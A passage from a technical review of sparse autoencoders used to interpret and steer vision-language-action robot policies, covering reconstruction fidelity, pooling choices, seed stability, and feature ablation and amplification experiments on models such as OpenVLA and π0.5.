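The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a code $z$ with one number per feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

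TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the set of columns is the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

Dead features never reach the top $k$, so the first term gives them no training signal. The second term trains them to predict the error $h - \hat h$ left by the active features.

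A sparse autoencoder for the example above can use the three directions as both the decoder's columns and the encoder's vectors, with no biases and $k = 1$. The activation for "arm moving left" at strength 2 with "gripper closing" at strength 0.5 is $h = 2v_2 + 0.5v_1 = (-0.7, 1.6)$. The encoder computes the three dot products $-0.7$, $1.7$ and $-0.86$, and TopK keeps only the second, so $z = (0, 1.7, 0)$. The decoder returns $\hat h = 1.7\,v_2 = (-1.02, 1.36)$. The squared error is 0.16, against a squared length of 3.05 for $h$, so the reconstruction captures about 95% of the activation by this measure, but $z$ contains no sign that the gripper is closing.

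Grant and colleagues apply TopK to each activation separately, with $k = 64$. Jin and colleagues use the same $k$ but apply TopK to a whole batch, so one activation can use more than 64 features and another fewer. Ahmed and colleagues use an older design that sets negative numbers to zero and penalizes the sum of the feature activations. The choice of design may matter little for some uses. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, found little difference between designs when they trained image classifiers on the feature activations.

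If a policy represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, the dictionary should have more features than the layer has coordinates. Grant and colleagues use four or eight times as many. Jin and colleagues use 32,768 features for OpenVLA's 4,096 coordinates, but in the deeper layers only 3 to 8% of those features are ever active. At layer 16, about 1,000 are active, which is fewer than the number of coordinates. Their simulation dictionaries for π0.5 have exactly as many features as coordinates, 2,048 in the backbone and 1,024 in the action expert, so they can't give every quantity its own direction if the superposition account is right.

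### What the autoencoders learn from

The training data are activations that researchers record while the policy runs. Jin and colleagues ran 50 rollouts on each LIBERO task and trained a separate autoencoder for every suite at four layers in each of three places:

- OpenVLA's language model, while it produces action tokens.
- The π0.5 backbone, while it processes the images and the instruction.
- The π0.5 action expert, at each denoising step and each position in the action chunk.

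That makes 48 autoencoders, each of which took a few hours to train on A100 processors. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders across five models. Each autoencoder was trained on 500,000 activations, taken from 50 action positions in each of about 10,000 passes through the network.

These datasets are small. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which studied language models, used 8 billion tokens of text for training, 16,000 times as many as the 500,000 robot activations. The robot activations are also less varied, because consecutive camera images look alike and the 50 positions of a chunk come from the same image.

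A sparse autoencoder may therefore work only in the environment it was trained on. Grant and colleagues tested this on X-VLA, a flow-matching model with 0.9 billion parameters. At the first layer, an autoencoder trained on LIBERO explained 99% of the variance in LIBERO activations but only 34% on simulated tasks with a different robot, the WidowX. By the middle of the network, it predicted WidowX activations no better than a constant guess.

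The choice of rollouts also matters. For their main comparisons, Grant and colleagues used only successful ones, so their dictionaries were trained without examples of dropped objects or missed grasps. Ahmed and colleagues include failures because they want to detect them. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes training an autoencoder on the image positions alone, with each rollout labeled by outcome.

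### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot

The usual measure of an autoencoder is the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Jin and colleagues added a behavioural test: at every step of a rollout, they replaced the activation $h$ at one layer with its reconstruction $\hat h$ and let the rest of the network continue from there. They made no other edit, so a perfect autoencoder would leave the success rate unchanged. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites, in percent.

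| Where | Variance explained | Success, original | Success, reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8 | 68.0 | 0.2 |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5 | 68.0 | 34.8 |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3 to 99.6 | about 96.8 | 95.8 to 97.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9 to 99.7 | 96.4 | 95.8 to 97.2 |

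OpenVLA's most accurate reconstruction stopped the robot completely, while a reconstruction with 40 times as much unexplained variance left π0.5 unharmed.

Jin and colleagues trace the difference to how the two models output actions. OpenVLA selects the action token with the highest score. Suppose that token 200, about 1.1 centimetres forward in the earlier example, scores 7.02, and token 128, almost no movement, scores 7.00. If the reconstruction lowers the first score by 0.03, the model selects token 128 and the arm barely moves. In a model that outputs a decimal number, an error this small would usually change the movement only slightly. Switching between neighbouring tokens does no harm, but near-ties can also occur between tokens that stand for very different actions.

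Errors also add up over the seven tokens of an action. If the reconstruction changed 1% of tokens, about 7% of actions would contain at least one wrong token, which could then cause errors in the tokens after it. Most failed rollouts ended in a stall, where the arm barely moved, so the next image looked the same and the policy again output almost no movement. Layer 31 probably did better because it is the last layer, so no later layers could amplify the error.

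Grant and colleagues independently got 0% success when they ran the original OpenVLA with autoencoder reconstructions at any layer except the last. On OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same backbone but outputs decimal numbers, success with the reconstructions averaged 80.1% over all 32 layers, against 95.4% without them. This fits the explanation, but OFT also predicts eight time steps at once and generates them in parallel, either of which could prevent stalls. Kim and colleagues had trained an intermediate version that generates chunks in parallel but outputs discrete tokens. Testing reconstructions in that version would separate the effect of decimal outputs from that of parallel chunks.

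Discrete tokens can't be the whole explanation, because X-VLA doesn't use them and still fell from 95.2% to 50.6%. Its autoencoders left only 0.8% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 7.2% for OFT. Explained variance gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the ones that determine the movement. In the example with $k = 1$, the reconstruction lost the gripper signal because it was weaker than the arm signal.

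Increasing $k$, the number of active features, can recover some of what the reconstruction loses. Grant and colleagues varied $k$ at two layers of the π0.5 action expert. Over the four suites, success was 45% with 32 active features, compared with 88% for the unedited policy in the same runs, and 85% with 128, compared with 86%. However, more active features make each code harder to interpret.

The two groups' results also differ for π0.5 at $k = 64$. Jin and colleagues found essentially no loss in the action expert, while Grant and colleagues measured a fall from 89.9% to 81.3% over all 18 layers. They used policies with different baseline success rates, different dictionary sizes and different versions of the TopK rule. Jin and colleagues' version may have helped by allowing more than 64 features for a difficult activation, but neither group tested this directly.

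### Averaging over the action positions

An action expert has one activation for each position in the chunk, 50 of them in π0.5. A per-token autoencoder encodes each activation separately. A mean-pooled one encodes their average and writes the same reconstruction to every position:

$$\hat h_s = \mathrm{Dec}\Big(\mathrm{Enc}\Big(\tfrac{1}{S}\sum_{r=1}^{S} h_r\Big)\Big) \quad \text{for every position } s.$$

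Pooling takes less compute and gives one code per prediction, which makes features easier to look for. But if a feature for closing the gripper is 0 in the first half of a chunk and 1 in the second, pooling replaces both values with their average, 0.5, and the network loses the information about when to close the gripper.

Grant and colleagues compared both versions on five models, averaging success over layers and suites. They also tested a temporal version, which is the per-token version with an extra training term that makes the codes of consecutive time steps similar.

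| Model | No autoencoder | Per-token | Temporal | Mean-pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9 | 81.3 | 71.5 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 46.2 | 7.3 |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 66.4 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 23.5 | 80.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 (diffusion transformer) | 83.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 | 82.6 |

For π0.5, per-token autoencoders also did better than mean-pooled ones at both other values of $k$, with three different random seeds, and with a quarter of the training data. The mean-pooled autoencoder explained more than 95% of the variance, so its collapse was not visible in the reconstruction error.

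The temporal version failed for a related reason. In one layer Grant and colleagues examined, the cosine similarity between consecutive codes was already 0.86 without the extra term and rose to 0.997 with it, so the codes barely changed as the robot moved from one phase of the task to the next. They tested the extra term only at its published strength, and a weaker one might do less damage.

They conclude that the right choice depends on the architecture, because some models store different information at each action position and others store nearly the same information at all of them. SmolVLA's insensitivity to this choice may simply reflect a milder intervention. Its code bypasses the usual layer function, so they trained and applied the autoencoders on the output of the feed-forward layer alone. The rest of the residual stream passed through unchanged, including whatever distinguished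 one position from another, whereas the other models had the whole stream replaced. Jin and colleagues saw a similar effect on OpenVLA's last layer in the Spatial suite, where success was 83% when they reconstructed only the feed-forward output and 67% when they reconstructed the whole stream.

The π0.5 backbone raises a similar problem. On the Object suite, mean-pooling reduced success to at most 5% at layers 0 to 13, but success stayed between 60 and 85% at layers 14 to 17. Grant and colleagues infer that late backbone activations hardly vary by position, but late layers may tolerate pooling mainly because little depends on their output. The action expert receives the backbone's information through stored attention values, which each layer computes from its input. An edit to layer 16's output therefore reaches the expert only through layer 17's stored values. The model discards layer 17's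 output, so editing it can't affect the robot, which is why Jin and colleagues skipped that layer.

Whether pooling works can depend on the signal, even within one model. In X-VLA, it works for the action positions but not for the instruction. When Grant and colleagues removed the instruction and added back its effect on the activations, the robot did the intended task in 54 of 90 rollouts with a per-token autoencoder and in 2 of 90 with a mean-pooled one. Ahmed and colleagues argue against pooling more generally. Swann and colleagues had earlier averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector and found that most features responded only to a narrow set of episodes. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result depends on how the autoencoder was built, and they find many general features by fitting theirs to each token separately.

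### Replacing the activation or adding the difference

To steer with an autoencoder, a researcher changes the code from $z$ to $z'$, for example by doubling one feature, and then has to put the result back into the network. There are two ways to do it. Replacement discards the original activation:

$$h' = \mathrm{Dec}(z').$$

Residual write-back keeps the original and adds only the difference that the edit makes:

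$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z).$$

The reconstruction error is $e = h - \mathrm{Dec}(z)$. The second formula then becomes $h' = \mathrm{Dec}(z') + e$, so the two methods differ by $e$, the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not reconstruct.

In the example with $k = 1$, the activation was $(-0.7, 1.6)$ and the code was $(0, 1.7, 0)$. Doubling the "left" feature and replacing the activation with the decoded result gives $(-2.04, 2.72)$, which loses the weak gripper signal. Residual write-back keeps that signal because it adds $1.7\,v_2$ to the original activation, giving $(-1.72, 2.96)$.

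Jin and colleagues tested their autoencoders with replacement and made their edits with residual write-back. At OpenVLA's last layer, replacement alone halved the success rate. With residual write-back, the policy still succeeded 68.7% of the time when they set randomly chosen features to zero, one at a time, about the same as the unedited policy's 68.0%.

With a mean-pooled autoencoder, residual write-back adds the same shift to every position, which preserves the differences between positions. Grant and colleagues tested it in one setting on each of three models. Success rose from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA. They have no such result for π0.5. The X-VLA and GR00T settings must be unusual, since mean-pooling with plain replacement averaged 80.4% and 82.6% on those models. Grant and colleagues also write that per-token results are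 the same under either method. That contradicts the formulas, because per-token reconstruction also has an error, which only replacement discards.

Residual write-back has two drawbacks. First, with no edit, $z' = z$ and the formula returns $h$ exactly, however bad the dictionary is. A high success rate under this method therefore doesn't show whether the features describe the policy's computation, and replacement remains the better test. Second, deleting a feature can leave part of the quantity behind. Setting the "left" feature to zero in the example removes $1.7\,v_2$ from an activation that contained $2\,v_2$, so 15% of the leftward signal stays in the stream. Even if the robot behaves as before after such an edit, the policy may still depend on the quantity.

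### Different seeds, different features

A sparse autoencoder starts training with random weights, and the random seed affects which features it finds. The same activations can have several equally good descriptions. One dictionary of features might contain "arm moving down" and "gripper open", while another contains "moving down with the gripper open" and "moving down with the gripper closed".

Paulo and Belrose measured how often this happens in language models. They trained pairs of autoencoders on identical data in identical order, changing only the seed, and matched the features one to one to maximize their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. The autoencoders shared 42% of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even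 when they compared nine autoencoders with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, so they weren't just noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a definitive list of what the model represents.

Jin and colleagues tested the effect of the random seed on the Goal suite by training three autoencoders for the last layer of OpenVLA and three for the last layer of the π0.5 action expert. Overall quality hardly varied. OpenVLA's explained variance was 99.50 or 99.51% every time, and the policy's success rate when it ran on the reconstructed activations was 32%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Individual features were much less stable. The researchers ranked features by how closely their activity followed events such as grasping,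 and any two autoencoders shared at most two of their top five. The full rankings agreed well, with median correlations of about 0.9, but a researcher who tests only the top few features would mostly be testing different ones after retraining.

The effect of removing a feature was more reproducible across autoencoders than the features themselves. For the π0.5 expert, Jin and colleagues picked the top three features from each of three autoencoders and set each feature to zero in new rollouts. For each autoencoder, success fell by an average of between 67.0 and 88.7 percentage points. So the finding that single features in this layer can make the robot fail doesn't depend on the random seed, although a claim about one particular feature might.

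Ahmed and colleagues report much better agreement, with two OpenVLA dictionaries trained from different seeds sharing 81 to 83% of their named features. The difference in design should help, because Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, like these, depend less on the seed than TopK ones. The figure also covers only features that passed a test for matching a concept such as "gripper closing next". In language models, features that recur across seeds tend to be easier to interpret, so the unnamed features in these dictionaries could be considerably less stable.

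## Selecting and scaling sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder produces a thousand or more unlabeled features for a single layer. Testing them all would take too long, even in simulation. Jin and colleagues ran five rollouts per task for each feature they edited, or 200 across the 40 LIBERO tasks. At that rate, testing the 1,024 features in one layer of the π0.5 action expert would require about 205,000 rollouts. Researchers therefore use recorded activations to pick a few promising features and edit only those.

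### Contrasting two actions

A researcher who already knows which action to change can look for features that differ between that action and its opposite. Khan, Boskov and colleagues, in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions* (2025), did this for the gripper in Magma, a VLA built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They collected pairs of inputs with similar scenes and instructions, in which the right action was to open the gripper in one and to close it in the other. They discarded features that rarely activated or that often activated in both cases, and averaged the differences between the remaining codes:

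$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(z_i^{\text{open}} - z_i^{\text{close}}\big).$$

While the robot runs, they encode the activation at layer 25 with a sparse autoencoder, add $\alpha v$ to the code, and replace the activation with the decoded result. Other researchers had trained the autoencoder on Llama 3 as a text model, before anyone trained the model to control a robot.

On a simulated task, putting a carrot on a plate, the edit made the gripper stay open longer. Feature 4909 differed most between the two actions, and amplifying it strongly affected the gripper but also activated other features. This is expected when the directions in a dictionary are not at right angles, because adding the direction $d_i$ changes the encoder's score for feature $j$ by $w_j \cdot d_i$, where $w_j$ is the encoder's vector for that feature. In the earlier example with three directions in two coordinates,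 subtracting one unit of "gripper closing" raises the scores of both "arm moving left" and "arm moving right" by 0.6.

It is surprising that a dictionary learned from text works on a robot policy at all. However, Khan and colleagues tested only one pair of opposite actions and report no comparison with random edits. They also report no success rates, and a gripper that stays open longer may never pick up the carrot.

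### General and memorized features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which features a policy uses across many tasks and which belong to a few training episodes, rather than starting from a target action. They trained autoencoders on OpenVLA and on two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and the other on DROID. They explain on their project page that linear probes would have needed labels for the quantities they were looking for. They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most, but could not interpret those directions.

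They describe each feature by four statistics:

- Onset count is the number of times the feature switches on in an episode.
- Episode coverage is the share of episodes in which it switches on at all.
- Activation magnitude is its average strength while it is on.
- Relative run length is how long it stays on, relative to the length of the episode.

A general feature typically activates briefly during the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many episodes. A memorized feature stays active through most of an episode, but only in a few episodes that share a scene. Memorized features can still be easy to understand. One feature in the DROID policy responds most strongly when the robot grasps chess pieces in one office, and more weakly to chess boards elsewhere. Swann and colleagues classify nearly all features as memorized, but they found a recognizable meaning for 95 of 120 randomly drawn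 features.

To classify thousands of features, they labelled 15 general and 15 memorized ones by hand, left out ambiguous cases, and fitted a logistic regression. For LIBERO the result was

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma\big(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell\big),$$

where $o$, $c$, $a$ and $\ell$ are the four statistics in the order above and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Take a feature that switches on twice in every episode, with magnitude 1 and a run length of 0.2. The sum is 1.83 and the probability is 86%. Another feature switches on once in 5% of episodes, with the same magnitude, and stays on for 80% of the time. Its sum is −1.99, which gives 12%.

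The table adds up the features from all the backbone layers they examined in each policy.

| Policy | Tasks in the data | Features | General | Memorized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 10 | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 40 | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 1,545 | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied fine-tuning data produces more general features. That is plausible, but the three rows differ in other ways too. The DROID row uses a separate classifier with different coefficients (−1.78, 0.74, 2.36, 0.35 and −1.04). A feature that activates briefly once in every episode, perhaps when the task is nearly done, with magnitude 1 and a run length of 0.1, has a 49% probability of being general under the LIBERO formula and 83% under the DROID formula. Some of the gap between the two π0.5 rows could therefore come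 from the difference in classifiers.

The OpenVLA row involves a different model, and Swann and colleagues describe its checkpoint as fine-tuned on the Spatial suite, while the activations come from Goal. If both descriptions are right, OpenVLA was processing tasks that its fine-tuning hadn't covered. Ahmed and colleagues' objection to averaging all the tokens of a frame applies to every row. The absolute percentages depend heavily on all these choices, and Swann and colleagues recommend reading only the relative differences.

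Swann and colleagues also tracked how features changed during fine-tuning on DROID. As training went on, features appeared in fewer episodes and stayed active for longer, both signs of memorization. Knowledge insulation, which stops the action expert's training signal from changing the backbone, seemed to reverse the trend. The differences were small. The median probability that a feature was general was 0.190 after 10,000 steps, 0.181 after 90,000, and 0.206 with knowledge insulation. They suggest that such statistics could one day be used to detect overfitting without rollouts, but say that this needs a more rigorous test.

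### Features in models that predict the future

Some robot policies learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, call them world-action models and extend the labels to them by splitting general features into two kinds. Reactive features describe the present, such as the fact that the robot is lifting something. Predictive features carry information about later states or actions. Three more statistics help to tell them apart:

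- Future consistency compares the feature's decoder direction with the model's activations at later steps, and keeps the highest cosine similarity.
- Horizon stability is how often a feature that is on now is still on several steps later.
- Action predictiveness is the share of the variance in upcoming actions that a regression on the feature's activation explains.

A classifier takes all seven statistics and labels each feature as memorized, reactive or predictive. Mai and colleagues applied it to three VLAs and four world-action models. Predictive features were clearest in LingBot-VA, which first generates future images and then works out the actions that lead to them. In models that use prediction only as a training objective, information about the future was more compressed. In a model that generates images and actions together, this information was mixed with other information about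 the trajectory.

The new statistics probably overcount predictive features. A robot's surroundings change little from one step to the next, so a feature that describes the present will also resemble the activations a few steps later. Horizon stability is high for any feature that stays on for a long time, but Swann and colleagues treat long activation as a sign of memorization. The framework also measures features without editing them, so it can't show whether a policy uses its predictions to choose actions.

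### Adding a general feature during a rollout

Swann and colleagues edited features in the LIBERO version of π0.5. They added a fixed multiple of one feature's decoder direction at every token position in layer 5 of the backbone, from the tenth time step to the end of the rollout.

One of the two features normally activates when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. When this feature was added, the robot approached the right object in each of three tasks, then hovered above it without picking it up. The other feature activates while the robot carries an object, and more strongly near the destination. When this feature was added, the robot skipped the grasp in all three tasks and went straight to the destination. In one task, it ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

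These results are more informative than a drop in success would be, because each edit kept the robot in the phase of the task that the feature normally marks. But they come from a handful of rollouts, with no success rates and no comparison against random directions. Swann and colleagues also warn that many features with a clear meaning had little or unpredictable effect on the robot. Adding memorized features sometimes drove the arm in a fixed direction and sometimes seemed to replay a memorized movement.

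The trials of March 2026 were all in simulation. Grant and colleagues describe a later result by the same group on DROID hardware, in which steering features of π0.5 influenced which object the arm selected when the instruction was empty. Without an instruction, little in the policy's input favors one object over another, so weak steering may be enough to determine the selection. Steering the arm away from an object that the instruction names would be a harder test.

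### Ranking features by events in the arm's motion

Someone has to watch video to find out what each of these features does. Jin and colleagues automate this step. They find important moments from the arm's motion alone, then score every feature by how sharply its activation changes at those moments.

The first step is to find points where the arm's path bends. Automatic Waypoint Extraction searches for the fewest points that can be joined by straight lines while staying within a fixed distance of the gripper's real path. If the gripper goes down to a bowl, lifts it, carries it across and lowers it onto a plate, the points will fall near the grasp, the top of the lift, the start of the descent and the release. Jin and colleagues call these moments keyframes and found between four and seven per rollout on average. The method misses anything that leaves the arm's path unchanged, such as an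 object slipping out of the gripper.

They then group similar keyframes from different rollouts of the same task into events. They describe each keyframe by five camera frames, the gripper's position and state, and how far the rollout has progressed, because position alone can't separate a grasp from a release that happens in almost the same place. They keep an event only if it occurs in at least half of the rollouts, which left 35 to 61 events per suite. A vision-language model wrote short descriptions of the OpenVLA events for human readers, but the ranking doesn't use them.

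To score a feature, they take its activations from five steps before a keyframe to five steps after it ($w = 5$) and compare them with three templates. At a distance of $\delta$ steps from the keyframe, the pulse template has the value

$$q_{\text{pulse}}(\delta) = 1 - \frac{|\delta|}{w+1}.$$

The step-up template is −1 before the keyframe and +1 from the keyframe onwards, and the step-down template has the opposite signs. The pulse template fits a feature that activates briefly, and the two step templates fit a feature that switches on or off and stays that way. Jin and colleagues subtract each template's mean, scale it to length 1, take its dot product with the activations, and set negative results to zero.

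With $w = 1$ there are three steps, the pulse template is $(-0.41, 0.82, -0.41)$, and the step-up template is $(-0.82, 0.41, 0.41)$. A feature with activations $(0, 3, 0)$ scores 2.4 on the pulse and 1.2 on the step up. For $(0, 3, 3)$ the scores are reversed. A constant feature, such as $(5, 5, 5)$, scores zero on every template, however active it is. The score for each event in a rollout comes from the best-fitting template, and averaging these scores over rollouts and events gives one score per feature.

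They compared this event-aligned ranking with two simpler ones, which rank features by their average activation near events or over the whole task. In OpenVLA, only 5% of the top features in the event-aligned ranking also appeared in the simpler ones. They drew a fourth group at random from the features that were ever active.

Retraining the autoencoder changes which features are at the top of this ranking. On a physical robot, however, Ahmed and colleagues recovered 86 to 100% of their concept-matched features when they trained with a second seed.

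### Setting one feature to zero

To test a feature, Jin and colleagues multiply its activation $z_i$ by a factor $\alpha$. With residual write-back, the layer's new activation is

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\, z_i\, d_i.$$

Scaling multiplies a feature's activation by a factor $\alpha$. A factor of 0 removes the feature, 1 changes nothing, and 1.5 increases the activation by 50%. The size of the edit is proportional to the feature's current activation, whereas Swann and colleagues add a fixed amount. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an activation of 4 rises to 6 and an activation of 0 stays at 0, so scaling can't switch on an inactive feature.

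The table shows the average success rate, in percent, when a single feature is set to zero. The features tested were the top five from each ranking for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5. Ranges cover four layers.

| Where | No edit | Event-aligned | Most active near events | Most active over the task | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
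| π0.5 backbone | about 96.8 | 94.2 to 96.0 | 94.7 to 96.7 | 94.0 to 96.7 | 95.8 to 96.3 |
| π0.5 action expert | 96.4 | 0.0 to 15.2 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 73.0 to 95.7 |

Removing an event-aligned feature from OpenVLA lowered success by 19.2 points on average, while removing random features raised it by an insignificant 0.7 points. With each of the other two rankings, the drop was about 4 points, so the timing of a feature's activity helped find important features that activity alone would have missed. Nearly all of the loss came from the top three features.

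In the π0.5 action expert, removing the features selected by any of the rankings stopped the robot almost completely. The event-aligned ranking had no advantage, and in the last layer, removing its features did slightly less damage than removing those selected by the other rankings. The expert appears to depend on many of its strongly active features, whether or not they follow events.

Removing features from the π0.5 backbone hardly changed the robot's movements, probably because edits there affect movement only through the action expert. However, Swann and colleagues changed the robot's behaviour considerably by adding a feature in the same backbone, probably because their edit was larger. Removing a feature takes away only what it was contributing at that moment, whereas a fixed addition can be much larger than anything the feature normally contributes.

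Comparisons with random features also need to account for the size of the edit, because a strongly active feature contributes a longer vector than a typical one and removing it is a bigger change. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment. They reduced the top event-aligned feature to 60% of its activation, measured the size of that change at every step, and made changes of the same size along other directions. In the last layer of the action expert, success was 99.0% without an edit, 77.0% with the autoencoder feature, 79.5% with a PCA direction and 89.0% with a random direction. The feature lowered success more than a random direction did, but the confidence intervals for the feature and the PCA direction overlap. On OpenVLA, no edit of this size made a detectable difference, so the 19.2-point loss from full removal still has no size-matched comparison.

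If a feature represented one event in one task, removing it should hurt performance on that task more than on others. Jin and colleagues selected the highest-scoring feature for each of 30 events in the Long suite, then edited each feature both in the task its event came from and in a different task.

| Model and edit | Loss on the feature's own task | Loss on another task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, α = 0 | 17.8 points | 17.3 points |
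| π0.5 action expert, α = 0.7 | 24.0 points | 26.9 points |

The losses are nearly equal. Jin and colleagues think the features are involved in movements that all the tasks share, such as reaching and grasping. The overall success rate can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the edits simply disrupted the network in general. One could check whether removing a "grasp" feature makes the robot fail at the grasp in both tasks.

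### The strength and timing of an edit

Jin and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0 (full removal) to 1 (no edit) in the π0.5 action expert on the Long suite. At every layer, success rose from near zero to normal within a narrow range of $\alpha$. On a real robot, an edit slightly stronger than intended could therefore make the arm unstable.

Part of the steepness may come from measuring task success, which can change suddenly even when the robot's motion changes gradually. A robot that lowers a bowl two centimetres off target may still succeed, but at four centimetres it may miss the plate. The edit also acts at each of the ten denoising steps and throughout the rollout, so small deviations can grow.

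Shorter edits do less damage. In a test on twelve tasks, Jin and colleagues chose starting positions from which the unedited π0.5 always succeeded, then set one feature in the expert's last layer to zero for different periods. Success was 16.7% when the feature was off for the whole rollout, 71.1% when it was off for the last 30 steps before the expected end, and 83.9% when it was off for the last 10. Switching it off for 30 steps earlier in the rollout reduced success to 58.3%, but they chose that period because the feature was most active then, so the edit was also stronger. When they switched off a random feature for the last 30 steps, success was 91.7%. Two of the twelve tasks were unaffected even when the chosen feature was off throughout.

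### Changing a movement without stopping the task

Making a robot fail is easier than changing how it does a task. To test whether steering could change how a robot does a task, Jin and colleagues measured how high it lifted a bowl before putting it down. On each of two LIBERO tasks, they tried three ranked and three random features from layer 5 of the action expert, at strengths from 0 to 2. In each task, amplifying one of the features made the robot lift the bowl higher at several strengths.

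At $\alpha = 1.5$, the bowl rose an average of 6.1 centimetres higher in one task and 7.2 in the other, and the robot completed all 30 rollouts of the first task and all 20 of the second. The 6.1-centimetre increase came from amplifying one of the random features. The ranking evidently isn't needed to find a feature that changes lift height, and a feature's high score doesn't indicate what amplifying it will do.

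These effect sizes are probably overestimates, because Jin and colleagues chose the best of several features after seeing the results. In a later experiment, they used different autoencoders and features, with 30 new starting positions. Amplifying the chosen feature by the same factor raised the bowl by 0.9 centimetres (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.5). Doubling the feature, a stronger edit, raised it by only 0.6 centimetres. A second feature raised a milk carton on another task, but no more than a random feature did.

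They also tested whether the bowl feature could produce a lift by itself, using an instruction unrelated to moving objects. Without any edit, the robot still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts, apparently because the scene alone suggested the task. With the feature amplified, the average lift was 4.1 centimetres lower. Together with the earlier results, this suggests that scaling can adjust a movement the policy is already making but can't start a new one.

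In their trials with red and yellow chips on the Mobile ALOHA arm, Jin and colleagues limited the strength of their edits because strong ones had made the simulated arm swing about. Features in the last layer of the action expert had the clearest effect. The more these features were suppressed, the farther the gripper stayed from the chips named in the instruction. Results for earlier layers were noisier. An arm that avoids the red chips doesn't necessarily move toward the yellow ones, and Jin and colleagues say that reliable control over the target has not yet been achieved.

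### When removing a feature changes nothing

Grant and colleagues tested features for particular concepts, such as an object or a type of motion, in five models. To rank features for each concept, they took the difference between a feature's activation in tasks that involve the concept and in tasks that don't, divided it by the standard deviation, and multiplied it by how often the feature was active. A feature therefore had to be both selective and common to rank highly. Removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model.

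The models differed widely in how often a single feature was critical. In most layers of the π0.5 action expert and the GR00T N1.5 diffusion transformer, at least 40% of single-feature removals lowered the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. In almost every layer of OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and the SmolVLA expert, less than 10% of removals had that large an effect. Model width did not explain these differences. The π0.5 result agrees with the collapses that Jin and colleagues found.

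Grant and colleagues interpret the many null results as redundancy, with several features carrying the same concept. Suppose that a policy closes the gripper whenever a later layer receives a signal of at least 1, and that three features each supply 0.6. Removing one feature lowers the signal from 1.8 to 1.2, so the gripper still closes, but removing two lowers it to 0.6 and the gripper stays open. Someone who removed one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the three mattered.

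A null result can also mean that the feature correlates with the concept but the policy doesn't use it. Removing all the features for a concept at once would help to distinguish this explanation from redundancy, if the experimenter also removed an equally large group of unrelated features for comparison. Jin and colleagues ran the closest existing test in the π0.5 backbone. In its first layer, removing single features lowered performance by at most about 4 points, but removing 16 random active features together lowered it by 15 to 90 points, depending on the suite. In layer 16, the same test had no clear effect. The first-layer result is consistent with redundancy, but removing 16 features is also a much larger edit, and these features had no concept in common.

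Success rates can also miss changes in how a robot moves. When Jin and colleagues removed event-aligned features from OpenVLA and the robot still completed the task, its gripper strayed an average of 4.5 centimetres from its unedited path, compared with 1.8 centimetres when they removed random features. Some removals that appear to have no effect in Grant and colleagues' data may also have changed the robot's movement.

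Some redundancy may come from the autoencoder itself, which gives every feature a single direction. An arm's horizontal direction of movement is an angle, which takes at least two dimensions to describe. An autoencoder might cover it with eight overlapping features, one for each 45-degree sector. Removing the feature for "forward and slightly left" would then leave most of the same information in its neighbours. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) instead looks for features with several dimensions.

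## Linear probes that read and correct a quantity

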